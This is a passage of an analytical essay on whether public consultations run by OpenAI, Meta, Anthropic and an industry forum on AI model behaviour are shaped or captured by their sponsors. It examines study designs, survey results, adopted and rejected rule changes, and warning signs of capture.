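OpenAI began with a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, announced in May 2023, which gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. The teams included the Philippine news organisation Rappler and a partnership between the think tank Chatham House and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese online consultation project. Each team chose its own questions and participants, so there is no single record of what the public said. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind its decisions, at least for the time being.

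The clearest product was a new team at OpenAI. In early 2024, OODA Loop reported that the company was forming a Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers to collect public input and "encode" it in OpenAI's products. OpenAI also said it would keep working with the grant teams and run pilots that used their prototypes to steer its models. The prototypes show how to consult people rather than what a model should do, so the grants are better judged by whether OpenAI used the methods than by an adoption rate.

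OpenAI writes its rules for model behaviour in a public document, the Model Spec, first published in May 2024. Its announcement of a major update nine months later, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people had reviewed both model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI wrote that early findings had "directly informed some modifications", and that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

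### The 2025 study

In August 2025 OpenAI published a larger attempt. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked about 1,000 people to judge a chatbot's answers and compared their judgments with the Model Spec.

OpenAI showed participants between five and 20 prompts and asked them to rank four possible answers to each and explain their choices, rather than to read or comment on the Spec itself. Participants also scored criteria for a good answer and could write their own. Most people find it easier to say which of four answers they prefer than to comment on a long rulebook, but OpenAI had chosen every prompt. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explained in *CoVal*, a later release of the study's data by OpenAI researchers, that a model had generated the prompts from 12 principles in the Spec that people might reasonably dispute. These included the rules on erotica and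 on targeted political manipulation, so the study did cover subjects on which people were likely to want something that OpenAI did not allow. Anything outside the 12 principles came up only if a participant raised it.

The participants lived in 19 countries, and about a third of them were in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own language. On average, only about 17 people judged each prompt. If half of them preferred one answer, the true share among similar people could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. Patterns across many prompts are more reliable, but 17 people are too few to show how opinion on one prompt differs between 19 countries.

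Participants never saw each other's suggestions, so nobody had to moderate them as CIP did with statements. Only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, so a good idea could not gain support from other participants the way a statement on Polis could. Before releasing the data in 2026, Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove criteria that ignored the instructions, contradicted themselves or had little to do with the prompt, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They kept criteria that conflicted with each other. They also published a shorter version, which they warned often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

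### How a model applied the rulebook

To compare participants' judgments with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. It called this model the Model Spec Ranker. On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

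The 80% figure measures participants' agreement with the ranker, and it may be a poor measure of their agreement with the Spec. Many of the Spec's rules are open to interpretation. OpenAI gave the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI also acknowledged that the ranker had been trained on human preferences, so it may have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people tend to like. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement was still close to 80%, the Spec would explain little of it. The figure also needs a baseline, because a random ranking would score 50% if OpenAI counted agreement by pairs of answers.

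OpenAI then used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new rules and used the ranker to see which drafts brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read a much larger group's responses as closely.

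Both methods infer a general rule from reactions to particular answers. Suppose most people prefer a blunt answer about a fake cancer cure to a polite one. They may want the chatbot to be blunt about all pseudoscience, or only when someone's health is at stake. OpenAI wrote that to be certain, it would have to go back and ask people about the proposed change and its effects. It did not do so, and admitted that it might have misread what participants meant.

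### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical constraints. Two secondary summaries report what OpenAI announced about the outcome. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, quotes the old and new wording of one adopted change. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of that change and of the two requests that OpenAI did not accept. The last column shows what became of each in the 27 October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025).

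| What participants favoured | Decision | Reason given | Model Spec, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | The old wording left room for doubt | Allowed, in the new wording |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale | Still barred |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards need more research and product work | Still barred by default; OpenAI "exploring" it for adults |

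OwnYourAI describes the first row as one of the adopted changes, so there were probably others. An example in the October Spec may be one of them. A user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is harmful, and the Spec's model answer is to write it, with the explanation that pseudo-scientific practices can be critiqued. Criticism of pseudoscience was one area where participants and the ranker had disagreed, but the example has no note of its origin.

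The adopted change was modest. The old rule already allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit an individual's or a group's characteristics to manipulate them. The new rule states that this includes content about a specific politician, party or campaign. OpenAI divided its proposals into clarifications, which the Spec's principles already supported, and changes of principle, which they did not. This one was a clarification. A clearer rule can still change what users get, because a model might have refused to write a speech for a candidate when the rule did not explicitly allow it.

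OpenAI also wrote that it was less likely to adopt a change to rules higher in the Spec's order of authority. Some rules are defaults that users can override, and others are fixed. The two requests that OpenAI did not adopt both concerned fixed rules. In the October version, the rule on political manipulation has the highest level of authority, and the rule on erotica has the next highest. A participant who preferred an explicit story to a tame one would not have known that this choice conflicted with a rule that users cannot change.

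The October Spec gives a fuller argument for the refusal on politics. In its example, a father of two daughters tells the chatbot that he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks it to change his mind. The chatbot may give him relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, but it may not tailor a case to his situation. If it did, anyone could get the same help by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. This is a good reason, but a person ranking four answers has no cause to think of it.

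OpenAI made a similar point about the whole study, which it had designed to reveal individual preferences on specific prompts without necessarily considering wider effects. Participants judged erotica, for instance, without weighing children's safety. The weakness that justified setting these answers aside was therefore part of OpenAI's design from the start. A deliberative poll would have explained the risks and then asked people again. If they had still wanted tailored political content, OpenAI would have needed to explain why its judgment of the risk was better than theirs.

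OpenAI had also heard the request about erotica before the study. According to the October Spec, many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first version came out in 2024, and OwnYourAI notes that the request matched OpenAI's earlier intentions. The participants added evidence of support for something the company was already considering.

### Going back to the participants

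For OpenAI's 2026 data release, Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study with 982 participants, 685 of whom had taken part in the first. The other 297 came from 31 countries. The researchers had participants rank new answers to 140 of the original prompts to test whether the first group's criteria predicted which answers people would prefer. Participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

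The result suggests that the criteria reflect some of what people want, though individuals often disagree. But the second study covered only answers and criteria, not rules. More than two thirds of the original participants were willing to return, so OpenAI could have shown them the proposed changes to the Spec, with the decision on each and the reasons, and asked whether it had understood their views correctly.

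OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms in which the company was investing. It names feedback forms, public criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs" as sources of past changes to the Spec. Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text.

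## How did Meta and the Industry-Wide Forum consult the public, and what followed?

Since 2022 Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, has sponsored a series of consultations called Community Forums, in which participants discuss the issues before giving their views. OpenAI's participants judged a chatbot's answers individually, and Anthropic's could vote on one another's statements but not discuss them. Meta's main partner is the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, directed by James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll. In November 2025 five other companies joined Meta in a similar exercise, the Industry-Wide Forum.

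Meta lists the forums in its online Transparency Center, and Meta later added the one on wearables.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | How Meta should approach climate misinformation | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, US | 257 |
| December 2022 | How far platform owners must prevent bullying in the metaverse (shared virtual-reality spaces) | 32 countries | Over 6,300 |
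| October 2023 | What principles should guide chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | How AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, should behave | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| November 2025 | Who should set the rules for AI wearables, such as smart glasses | India, US | 550 |
| November 2025 | How people should use AI agents (Industry-Wide Forum) | India, US | 503 |

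### From the topic to the second survey

Meta looks for topics that matter to society, involve hard trade-offs and have several possible solutions that reach beyond a single product, so whether it should launch a particular product would not qualify. Two Meta teams and the Stanford lab chose the topics for the 2023 forum together, according to Democracy Technologies, an outlet whose reporter observed some of the sessions by invitation.

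*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how the 2023 forum found its participants. Meta picked the four countries, and the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people there. About 5,500 were interested in taking part, of whom about 4,000 were invited and 1,545 attended. The 1,500 who were interested but not invited formed a control group that could take both surveys.

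The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies research on human behaviour, wrote the educational materials. An advisory committee checked the briefing and supplied many of the experts. Each proposal came with arguments for and against it.

Participants met online in groups of eight to 12, with no human moderator. Stanford's software announced each proposal, kept a queue of speakers, limited them to 45 seconds and prompted quiet members to speak. The reporter heard substantive discussions, but many speakers did not realise they could give up unused time, so groups often sat in silence. Some people never turned on their cameras. Each group then proposed questions for a panel of six experts. Finally, participants took the survey again, rating most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

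Moderation software has no financial interest in winning another contract, but its designers decide which arguments it presents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported that after the 2025 wearables forum, 20% of American participants agreed that the platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions". Over 90% agreed that it gave everyone a chance to take part. Without the same figures for human moderators, it is hard to tell whether 20% is high.

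### Separating the effect of the discussion

People may change their minds between two surveys because of the news, or simply because they answer differently the second time. The Stanford team therefore subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

One proposal would have let chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them. American participants' average rating fell from 5.11 to 4.15, while the control group's fell from 5.14 to 4.77, so the effect was about −0.6 points. This proposal produced the largest effect among both the Americans and the Brazilians. If Meta had wanted to make people more relaxed about their data, the discussions had the opposite effect here.

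The team tested whether opinion changed on 36 proposals in each country. If the discussions had no effect, about two changes per country would be statistically significant by chance. There were four in the United States, seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and 11 in Spain, so the American forum changed fewer opinions than the Spanish one.

Chang and colleagues called the participants highly representative and the results generalisable to each country's population, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Although the control group resembled the participants in age, education and initial opinions, both groups came from people who had said they were interested. Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed took part in the forum. The survey firm weighted the results for characteristics such as age and education, but not for experience with chatbots.

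Among the American participants, 59.5% had already used ChatGPT or something similar. Seven months earlier, Huang and colleagues had found that a slightly smaller share of Americans had either heard of ChatGPT or used it, so the forum probably attracted more users than average. American users were 20 to 30 percentage points more favourable than non-users to letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance. Americans as a whole may therefore have been warier than the forum's results suggest. The people who declined to take part had also answered YouGov's first survey, so the lab could compare their opinions with the participants' if that survey covered those opinions.

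### What participants wanted

The table gives the share in favour of seven proposals after the 2023 discussions.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 78% | 78% | 77% | 73% |
| Use past conversations without informing the user | 30% | 25% | 38% | 34% |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed | 78% | 74% | 84% | 75% |
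| The same, if the user can also see and delete them | 83% | 81% | 88% | 78% |
| Use data such as online activity to personalise answers | 65% | 32% | 59% | 43% |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 63% | 58% | 62% | 52% |
| Use conversational tactics to draw out deep feelings, if the user is informed | 71% | 56% | 66% | 56% |

Meta earns most of its money from advertising that relies on data about its users, so the German and American answers on online activity were awkward for the company. The support for keeping chatbots out of romance was also awkward, because that would limit how chatbots can hold people's attention. The answers on memory and humanlike chatbots suited Meta better, because participants would let it build these features as long as it informed people.

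The wording of the proposals also mattered. In Brazil, 78% wanted chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, but 64% said that users should be allowed to interact with chatbots in any legal way they wanted. A company that wanted to offer romantic chatbots could quote the second figure, and a critic could quote the first.

At the metaverse forum in 2022, participants wanted Meta and other platform owners to do more. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%. Support for acting against the creators of spaces with repeated bullying rose from 57% to 67%, and 85% wanted such spaces to carry a warning for visitors. These measures would cost Meta money, although access to private video would also give it more information about its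 users.

The lab wrote that participants had declined to endorse harsher penalties. Only 43% wanted platforms to remove the spaces, and 45% wanted to ban their creators from making more. But a narrow majority, 54%, supported stopping the creators from earning money from them, which the lab also listed among the harsher penalties.

In 2025 participants discussed AI glasses, which Meta sells. The share of Americans opposed to glasses that always process their surroundings and automatically choose what to record rose from 55% to 73%. About 86% wanted to control this themselves, and only 39% thought the glasses would help them with daily tasks. Some other results were more convenient for Meta. More participants supported letting wearers decide how the glasses are used in public (68%) than supported leaving it to governments (39%). But only 24% supported leaving it to companies, and support for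 having no rules fell from 36% to 24%.

All three proposals on recording dealt with whether the glasses or the wearer should decide what to record, and none gave the people being recorded a say. Participants raised that problem themselves, and one worried about "other people that may not want to be captured".

The published results also have gaps. According to the lab's introduction, participants considered sharing their data in exchange for better AI. Its tables comparing urban, suburban and rural participants include two questions on this, and all three groups gave sharing personal financial data an average rating below 5 out of 10. But the lab did not report a whole-sample result alongside the other proposals. It also covered only the 319 Americans, although Meta's list includes India. The missing results may be in a separate report, since the forum had a second theme, frontier AI.

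### Americans became less positive about AI

Before the 2023 discussions, 49.8% of the 393 American participants thought AI had a positive impact, and afterwards 54.4% did. The share also rose among participants in the other three countries. The team compared participants' changes with the control group's for the proposals but not for this question, so some of the increase may have happened without the forum.

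A rise like this suits a company that sells AI. Participants may have learned what the technology could do for them, received too favourable a briefing, or warmed to the hosts after an enjoyable weekend. A good test would be to repeat the forum with a briefing by an organisation critical of AI.

At the 2025 forum, the American share rose from 38.2% before the discussions to 47.2% afterwards. It rose more than in 2023, but from a starting point 11.6 points lower. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reported that the "after" share fell 9.7 points between the two years, but its own figures show a fall of 7.2. In one place it also attributed the 2025 figure to the Industry-Wide Forum, held the same month. The two years had different participants, so the drop could partly reflect who volunteered. Still, Stanford included this unflattering comparison in a report on a Meta forum, and a facilitator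 anxious to please its sponsor might have left it out.

The 2024 forum took place in countries that were mostly more enthusiastic about AI. Before the discussions, between 71% and 77% of participants in Nigeria, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and India thought AI had a positive impact, compared with 63% in South Africa. Meta concluded in *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the public in these regions broadly supported personalised AI. This may be true, but it doesn't show that Germans or Americans would agree. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes the forum as five independent deliberations, one per country.

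### How Meta summarised the chatbot results

Meta published its own selection of the 2023 results in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, written by Broxmeyer, a governance director at the company. It reported that most people thought AI had a positive impact, that most would let chatbots use past conversations, and that most would accept humanlike chatbots, in both cases if the chatbots informed people. It did not mention that over 70% in every country wanted to keep chatbots out of romance, or that Germans and Americans mostly didn't favour using online activity to personalise answers.

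Two of the claims do not match Stanford's tables. Broxmeyer wrote that the deliberations had increased agreement with using past conversations. Agreement rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany, and Spain was the only country where participants' ratings rose significantly more than the control group's. Broxmeyer may have been thinking of the version that let users delete their history, which gained support everywhere.

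Broxmeyer also wrote that participants' perspectives had changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions. In the Stanford report, 20.5 points is the increase in the share of German participants who correctly answered a quiz question about what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate". The largest shift in opinion on any proposal was about 16 points. These mistakes look more like careless reading than deception, and Meta linked its summary to the full results, so readers could check.

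### What changed at Meta

Meta promised little in advance. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), which announced the chatbot forum, Meta wrote only that the principles participants favoured "could then help inform our systems". Democracy Technologies reported that there was no prior agreement on any specific follow-up, and that some participants were unsure why Meta was consulting them. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, said it was understandable that people wanted a company to be truly committed to using the results. At the metaverse forum, 79% of participants had been confident that Meta would take their answers seriously.

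On its overview page, updated in March 2026, Meta names one product change. It says the metaverse forum played a direct role in adding "mute assist", which automatically detects speech in public worlds, to the creator tools on its virtual-reality platform Horizon. The change is real and specific, but mute assist works in public spaces, and Meta had chosen to focus the forum on closed ones. Participants also answered questions about public spaces, but Meta does not connect the tool in its overview to any of the 56 proposals they rated.

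In Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, also updated in March 2026, the company credits the chatbot forum with three further influences:

- It guided features that tell users about AI and their data, such as notifications.
- It informed the company's strategy on chatbot memory.
- It helped a team choose a more neutral default style for AI agents.

All three changes are consistent with the results. For example, between 66% and 73% of participants in each country wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default. But Meta does not give dates, describe its plans before the forum or list the proposals it rejected. A company would have good commercial reasons to add memory to a chatbot anyway, and participants' support made this easier. An outsider therefore cannot calculate an adoption rate or tell whether the forum caused any of these changes. Meta also wrote that it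 would keep returning to the 2023 results because they concerned lasting values, so it is hard to say when the company will have finished responding.

The page does not mention the romance result. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, and Meta said it had removed the passages. The forum's proposals did not deal with children separately, but limiting chatbots to friendly companionship would have ruled out such conversations. This is the clearest known conflict between Meta's rules and a forum result. There is no public evidence on whether the staff who wrote the rules had seen the result.

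Weeks later, in *Let the Public Govern AI*, the Stanford lab's associate director called the news about the guidelines a reminder that a small group often writes such rules behind closed doors (Siu, 2025). Siu praised the Community Forums, which the lab helps to run, but wrote that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and called for policymakers to create incentives for public deliberation.

### The facilitators and their money

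The Behavioural Insights Team wrote that Meta had sponsored the 2023 forum, which the consultancy "designed and delivered" with Stanford, but did not say how much Meta paid. Chang and colleagues described the relationship between Meta and the lab as a collaboration. They wrote that YouGov "was commissioned" to recruit participants, without saying who commissioned it. These accounts do not include enough information to calculate how much of either facilitator's income came from Meta, or to check whether Meta could have delayed a report.

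The repeat work is easier to see. The consultancy worked on the first three forums, and the Stanford lab has worked on the last five in the table. The Behavioural Insights Team also evaluated earlier forums it had helped run, concluded that they were feasible and produced useful recommendations, and ended its article by inviting new clients to get in touch. It had an obvious interest in finding that the method worked. But it also reported that participants in Spain and Brazil strongly opposed romantic relationships with chatbots, and Stanford published the full tables, which contradict parts of Meta's summary.

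Aviv Ovadya, who works on technology governance, watched the metaverse forum as an embedded observer. In a 2023 account for Wired, Ovadya reported seeing no attempt to force a result, but wanted participants to have more power and the process to be more open. Ovadya was unpaid, so a fee cannot explain this favourable judgment. Observers can notice a biased expert or a moderator cutting off a critic, but they may not learn which questions a company dropped before the forum began.

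### The Industry-Wide Forum

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched the Industry-Wide Forum with Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. The lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents* announced two more sponsors. Having six sponsors made the lab less dependent on any one of them, but all six had a business interest in AI agents, so none was likely to ask whether people wanted agents at all.

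In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States took part, using the same software and the same sequence of briefing, discussion and expert panels. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the outsiders who checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. They included academics from two Indian institutions, the US digital rights non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, and CIP, which had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. Some also answered participants' questions as experts.

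This is a stronger check than a review by the companies' own staff, and naming the reviewers lets others ask them about it. CIP was less independent than the other reviewers because it was also advising the companies' group.

Participants favoured agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if people had privacy protections and could approve an action before the agent finished it. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

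Companies could follow these findings by adding safeguards, without holding back a product. In its announcement, the lab gave no percentages and invited readers to write in for a full briefing. Meta's page, updated in March 2026, links to a full report by the lab.

The companies' public responses were general. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underscored the importance of the company's "key focus areas" of security, privacy and safeguards. A sponsor that hears the public confirm its existing priorities has no reason to change them. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, said technology serves people better when it is grounded in their feedback. Neither executive named a decision the forum had changed, though only a few months had passed.

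A month before the Industry-Wide Forum, the same lab polled people about regulation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the poll, which was based on a Colorado law that governs automated decisions about people. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The method can therefore be used to ask the public what the law should require of companies. On government, Meta's wearables forum asked only whether governments should decide how people use the glasses. It did not offer participants specific laws to consider.

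The lab planned a second Industry-Wide Forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a wider range of questions about agents.

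## Which warning signs apply to AI companies' consultations?

When a patient group praises its sponsor's drug, the FDA still decides whether to approve it. An AI company that consults the public about its chatbot is asking about its own conduct, and it alone decides what to do with the answers. Usually no law requires it to explain its decision. There may be no independent decision for a sponsor to capture, so the first question is whether the word "capture" fits.

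### Is there anything to capture?

On one view, these consultations are user research, so ignoring some of the answers is not capture, just as it wouldn't be if a carmaker asked drivers about dashboards and ignored half of what they said. Some of the publicity supports this view. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced that the Industry-Wide Forum would improve "product market fit", meaning how well a product suits its potential buyers.

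But the same sentence of the announcement said that the forum would help build "trust and legitimacy with users", and Fishkin called the forum a step toward "democratizing the discourse" about AI agents. OpenAI wrote that a key goal of its 2025 study was to make the way it shapes its models more legitimate. Ordinary product research, such as a carmaker's focus group on dashboards, does not need to provide legitimacy. Critics of "participation-washing" object that companies claim democratic authority without giving up any power. van Geuns (2025) argues in *Beyond the Façade* that companies fund advisory councils and then keep the right to ignore them. The essay is about incentives and names no company or consultation, so it offers little evidence that any particular process was a sham.

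The Odyssean Institute says OpenAI's 2023 grant programme looks like "market research masquerading as a public good", because the teams could only advise and their work had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about releasing models. The institute promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, which gives it a reason to criticise other methods, but OpenAI itself had said that the results would not bind it.

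Much of this criticism goes back to Sherry Arnstein, an American planner who in 1969 arranged forms of participation on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein called the middle rungs, including consultation, tokenism. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), an Ada Lovelace Institute study of AI companies, placed the methods that practitioners mentioned on this ladder, with surveys near the bottom and citizens' juries and other deliberative methods near the top. Meta's forums would sit far above OpenAI's ranking exercise on this ladder, yet Meta's participants had no more power over the outcome than OpenAI's did. Critics therefore have to look at who makes the decision, since the method alone doesn't show this.

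Capture, as defined at the start, can affect what participants say or what they obtain. The second part of the definition seldom applies here, because a company that promised participants nothing can hardly deprive them of a result. The first part still applies, since a company can steer what people say or misreport it, and this matters when somebody else relies on the result. Meta's inaccurate summary of its 2023 forum, for example, was addressed to the public. The Industry-Wide Forum also had a purpose beyond the sponsors' own products. According to its announcement, it would support the development of industry standards over time. Regulators and customers may later trust such standards without having seen the questions behind them, and the consultation would then work much like a patient group's testimony. If the companies had kept the findings to their product teams, the consultation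 could fairly be called user research.

### Six signs, four processes

"Present" in the table means that public documents show the feature. "Not checkable" means that the public documents leave the matter open.

| Warning sign | Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic) | Collective alignment (OpenAI) | Meta's forums | Industry-Wide Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda control | Present: only the chatbot's behaviour was in scope | Present: OpenAI chose every prompt | Present: Meta helps choose the topics | Present: asked how to use agents, not whether |
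| Selective uptake | Not checkable: one known adoption, no reasons for the rest | Present: clarified one rule, kept two fixed ones | Not checkable: no list of rejected proposals | Not checkable: no sponsor has named a decision |
| Facilitator dependence | Not checkable: any payment to CIP is unknown | Present: OpenAI's own staff ran the study | Not checkable: repeat work is known, payments are not | Not checkable: payments to the lab are unknown |
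| Positions that match funding | Absent: only sampled individuals gave views | Absent: only sampled individuals gave views | Not checkable: advisers' comments on the briefing are unpublished | Not checkable: reviewers are named, their comments are unpublished |
| Hidden sponsorship | Absent: Anthropic published the results | Absent: OpenAI published the results | Absent: the forums carry Meta's name | Absent: all six sponsors are named |
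| Sponsor turns statements into rules | Present: the research team reworded them | Present: staff and a model drafted the rules | Not checkable: steps from results to products are unpublished | Not checkable: steps from results to products are unpublished |

Ten of the 24 cells are unknown, and eight of those belong to Meta's forums and the Industry-Wide Forum. OpenAI's study has the most signs present, four, but it is also the only process with no unknown cells, because OpenAI described its method in enough detail for outsiders to find fault with it. Ranking the processes by the number of signs present would therefore favor the sponsors that published least.

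### Agenda control and selective uptake

The warning sign of agenda control applies unchanged to AI companies' consultations, because the company chooses the subject, as British American Tobacco did. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, warn that firms may leave out contentious matters, deliberately or not, and offer only the options that disturb their business least. Meta says the Industry-Wide Forum's guiding questions are how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them, both of which assume that people will use agents.

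*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. None of the four processes is known to have asked about a pause. Without asking, their organisers cannot know whether support would rise or fall after a briefing and a discussion.

Companies can reasonably defend a narrow agenda, since a chatbot can be used for almost anything and a discussion of everything is hard to act on. A practitioner whom Groves and colleagues interviewed recalled a project in which members of the public discussed the benefits, harms and uses of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company did not find it useful. A narrow agenda is more suspicious when participants raise the missing subject themselves, as they did with bystanders' privacy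 at Meta's wearables forum.

Selective uptake also applies directly, but it is harder to say what counts as costly for an AI company. The two requests OpenAI did not accept, for erotica and for tailored political content, would have loosened restrictions. That might have attracted more customers, so OpenAI was not obviously protecting its revenue by refusing. It may have been protecting its reputation, or the people whom such content could harm. The "present" in that cell is therefore weak evidence of capture.

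Better evidence would be how a company responds to requests that would reduce its income, such as the request at Meta's 2023 forum to keep chatbots out of romance.

### Facilitators, partners and named sponsors

A company that runs its own consultation has no outside facilitator who might depend on it, but its employees depend on it more than any contractor would, because they have no other clients. One practitioner at a large AI company told Groves and colleagues about being instructed, after a project with the public, to "go back and get a different answer". This is one anonymous person's memory of an unnamed project, and nothing links it to any of the four processes, but it shows that the pressure that consultants described in Australia can also occur inside an AI company.

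Outside facilitators have other clients, but in this field many of those clients are AI companies. CIP has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Industry-Wide Forum. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also planned to draw on CIP's Global Dialogues, a series of public consultations about AI, for the Industry-Wide Forum. The lab also runs Meta's forums.

Few organisations know how to do this work, which could innocently explain why the same names recur. Many of Groves's interviewees said that AI companies' own staff lacked the training for it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also lists projects outside this group of sponsors, including a national poll in Taiwan on information integrity, and a broad client list makes a facilitator less dependent on any one sponsor. But a facilitator with six sponsors from the same industry could still worry about its reputation among all of them.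 "All the AI companies just look at each other", one interviewee said. Because the contracts are private, outsiders cannot tell whether this worry has ever changed a report.

Checking whether participants' positions match their funding is useful for patient groups, which may need the same company's grant next year, but much less useful for people recruited by a polling firm. These people typically receive one payment and never deal with the sponsor again, so they have little to gain by pleasing it. For them, it is more useful to check who agreed to take part and what they read beforehand.

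The sign works better for the organisations around a consultation, such as those that review the briefing, run the sessions or explain the results to the public. Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, wrote that a recurring theme of the forums was that people were open to various uses of chatbots "as long as they're properly informed". Like Meta's own summary, this statement fits the results on memory but leaves out those on romance, although Siu's lab had published both in full. To apply the sign to reviewers, an outsider would need to know who funds them and what they asked the organisers to change.

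Hidden sponsorship is the weakest of the six signs here, because all of the sponsors put their names on the results. Participants may have known less than readers, since the instructions for Anthropic's exercise, according to Huang and colleagues, described the organisers as a team of AI researchers who wanted their AI to reflect the public's values. Even if participants never learned which company it was, that would not be sinister, because pollsters often withhold a client's name to avoid influencing the answers. The sign is more useful for political campaigns that AI companies pay for, such as OpenAI's child-safety coalition in California.

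### When the sponsor writes the rule

Consultations about model behaviour need an additional warning sign, because someone has to turn the public's statements into training rules. The sign is that the sponsor's staff or model does this work, since the sponsor could then change what the public asked for after the consultation ends. This sign has no close equivalent among patient groups, whose letters reach the regulator in their own words.

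Huang and colleagues acknowledged that merging and rewording statements gave them "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning choices that could affect the result. To limit their own influence, they had two people separately split the statements into distinct ideas and three people separately merge the duplicates, and they settled disagreements by consensus. These are good precautions against one person's bias, but they would not catch a bias that all the researchers shared, and Huang and colleagues describe no step at which participants approved the final wording.

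The Odyssean Institute sees the odder principles on the list as evidence of a different fault, that the organisers explained too little about how language models work. Even if they did explain too little, the list could still be an accurate record of poorly informed requests.

OpenAI's work contains a clearer example of how meaning can shift. Hitzig and colleagues published participants' criteria for good answers in a full version and a short version. A language model helped write the short version, and people reviewed it. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full version includes one criterion that the chatbot should state a clear moral objection and another that it should keep a neutral tone and not scold. Participants rated both positively on average, but the short version omits them. It also replaces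 a criterion that the chatbot should avoid "endorsing or repeating" sexist stereotypes with a stronger instruction to challenge them.

The short version was a research dataset, and OpenAI did not present it as a set of rules for its models. Most people would probably accept the stronger instruction, but the participants had not asked for one quite that strong. Readers can notice the change only because OpenAI released both versions.

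The proposals for the Model Spec went through more stages, because the research team revised the drafts again during OpenAI's internal reviews. OpenAI acknowledged that the process might not offer enough legitimacy, because its many automated parts are harder for people to interpret, and that its results could vary with the model used.

Every consultation about model behaviour needs someone to turn participants' statements into rules, so that step alone is almost no evidence of capture. Suspicion should depend on whether outsiders can compare the participants' words with the final rule and whether participants had a chance to object to it. Anthropic and OpenAI allowed some comparison by publishing data, but neither asked participants to approve the result. A simple test would be to give the same raw statements to a team with no ties to the company and check whether the company's rules differ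 from that team's in ways that suit the company.

### What practitioners said before most of these consultations

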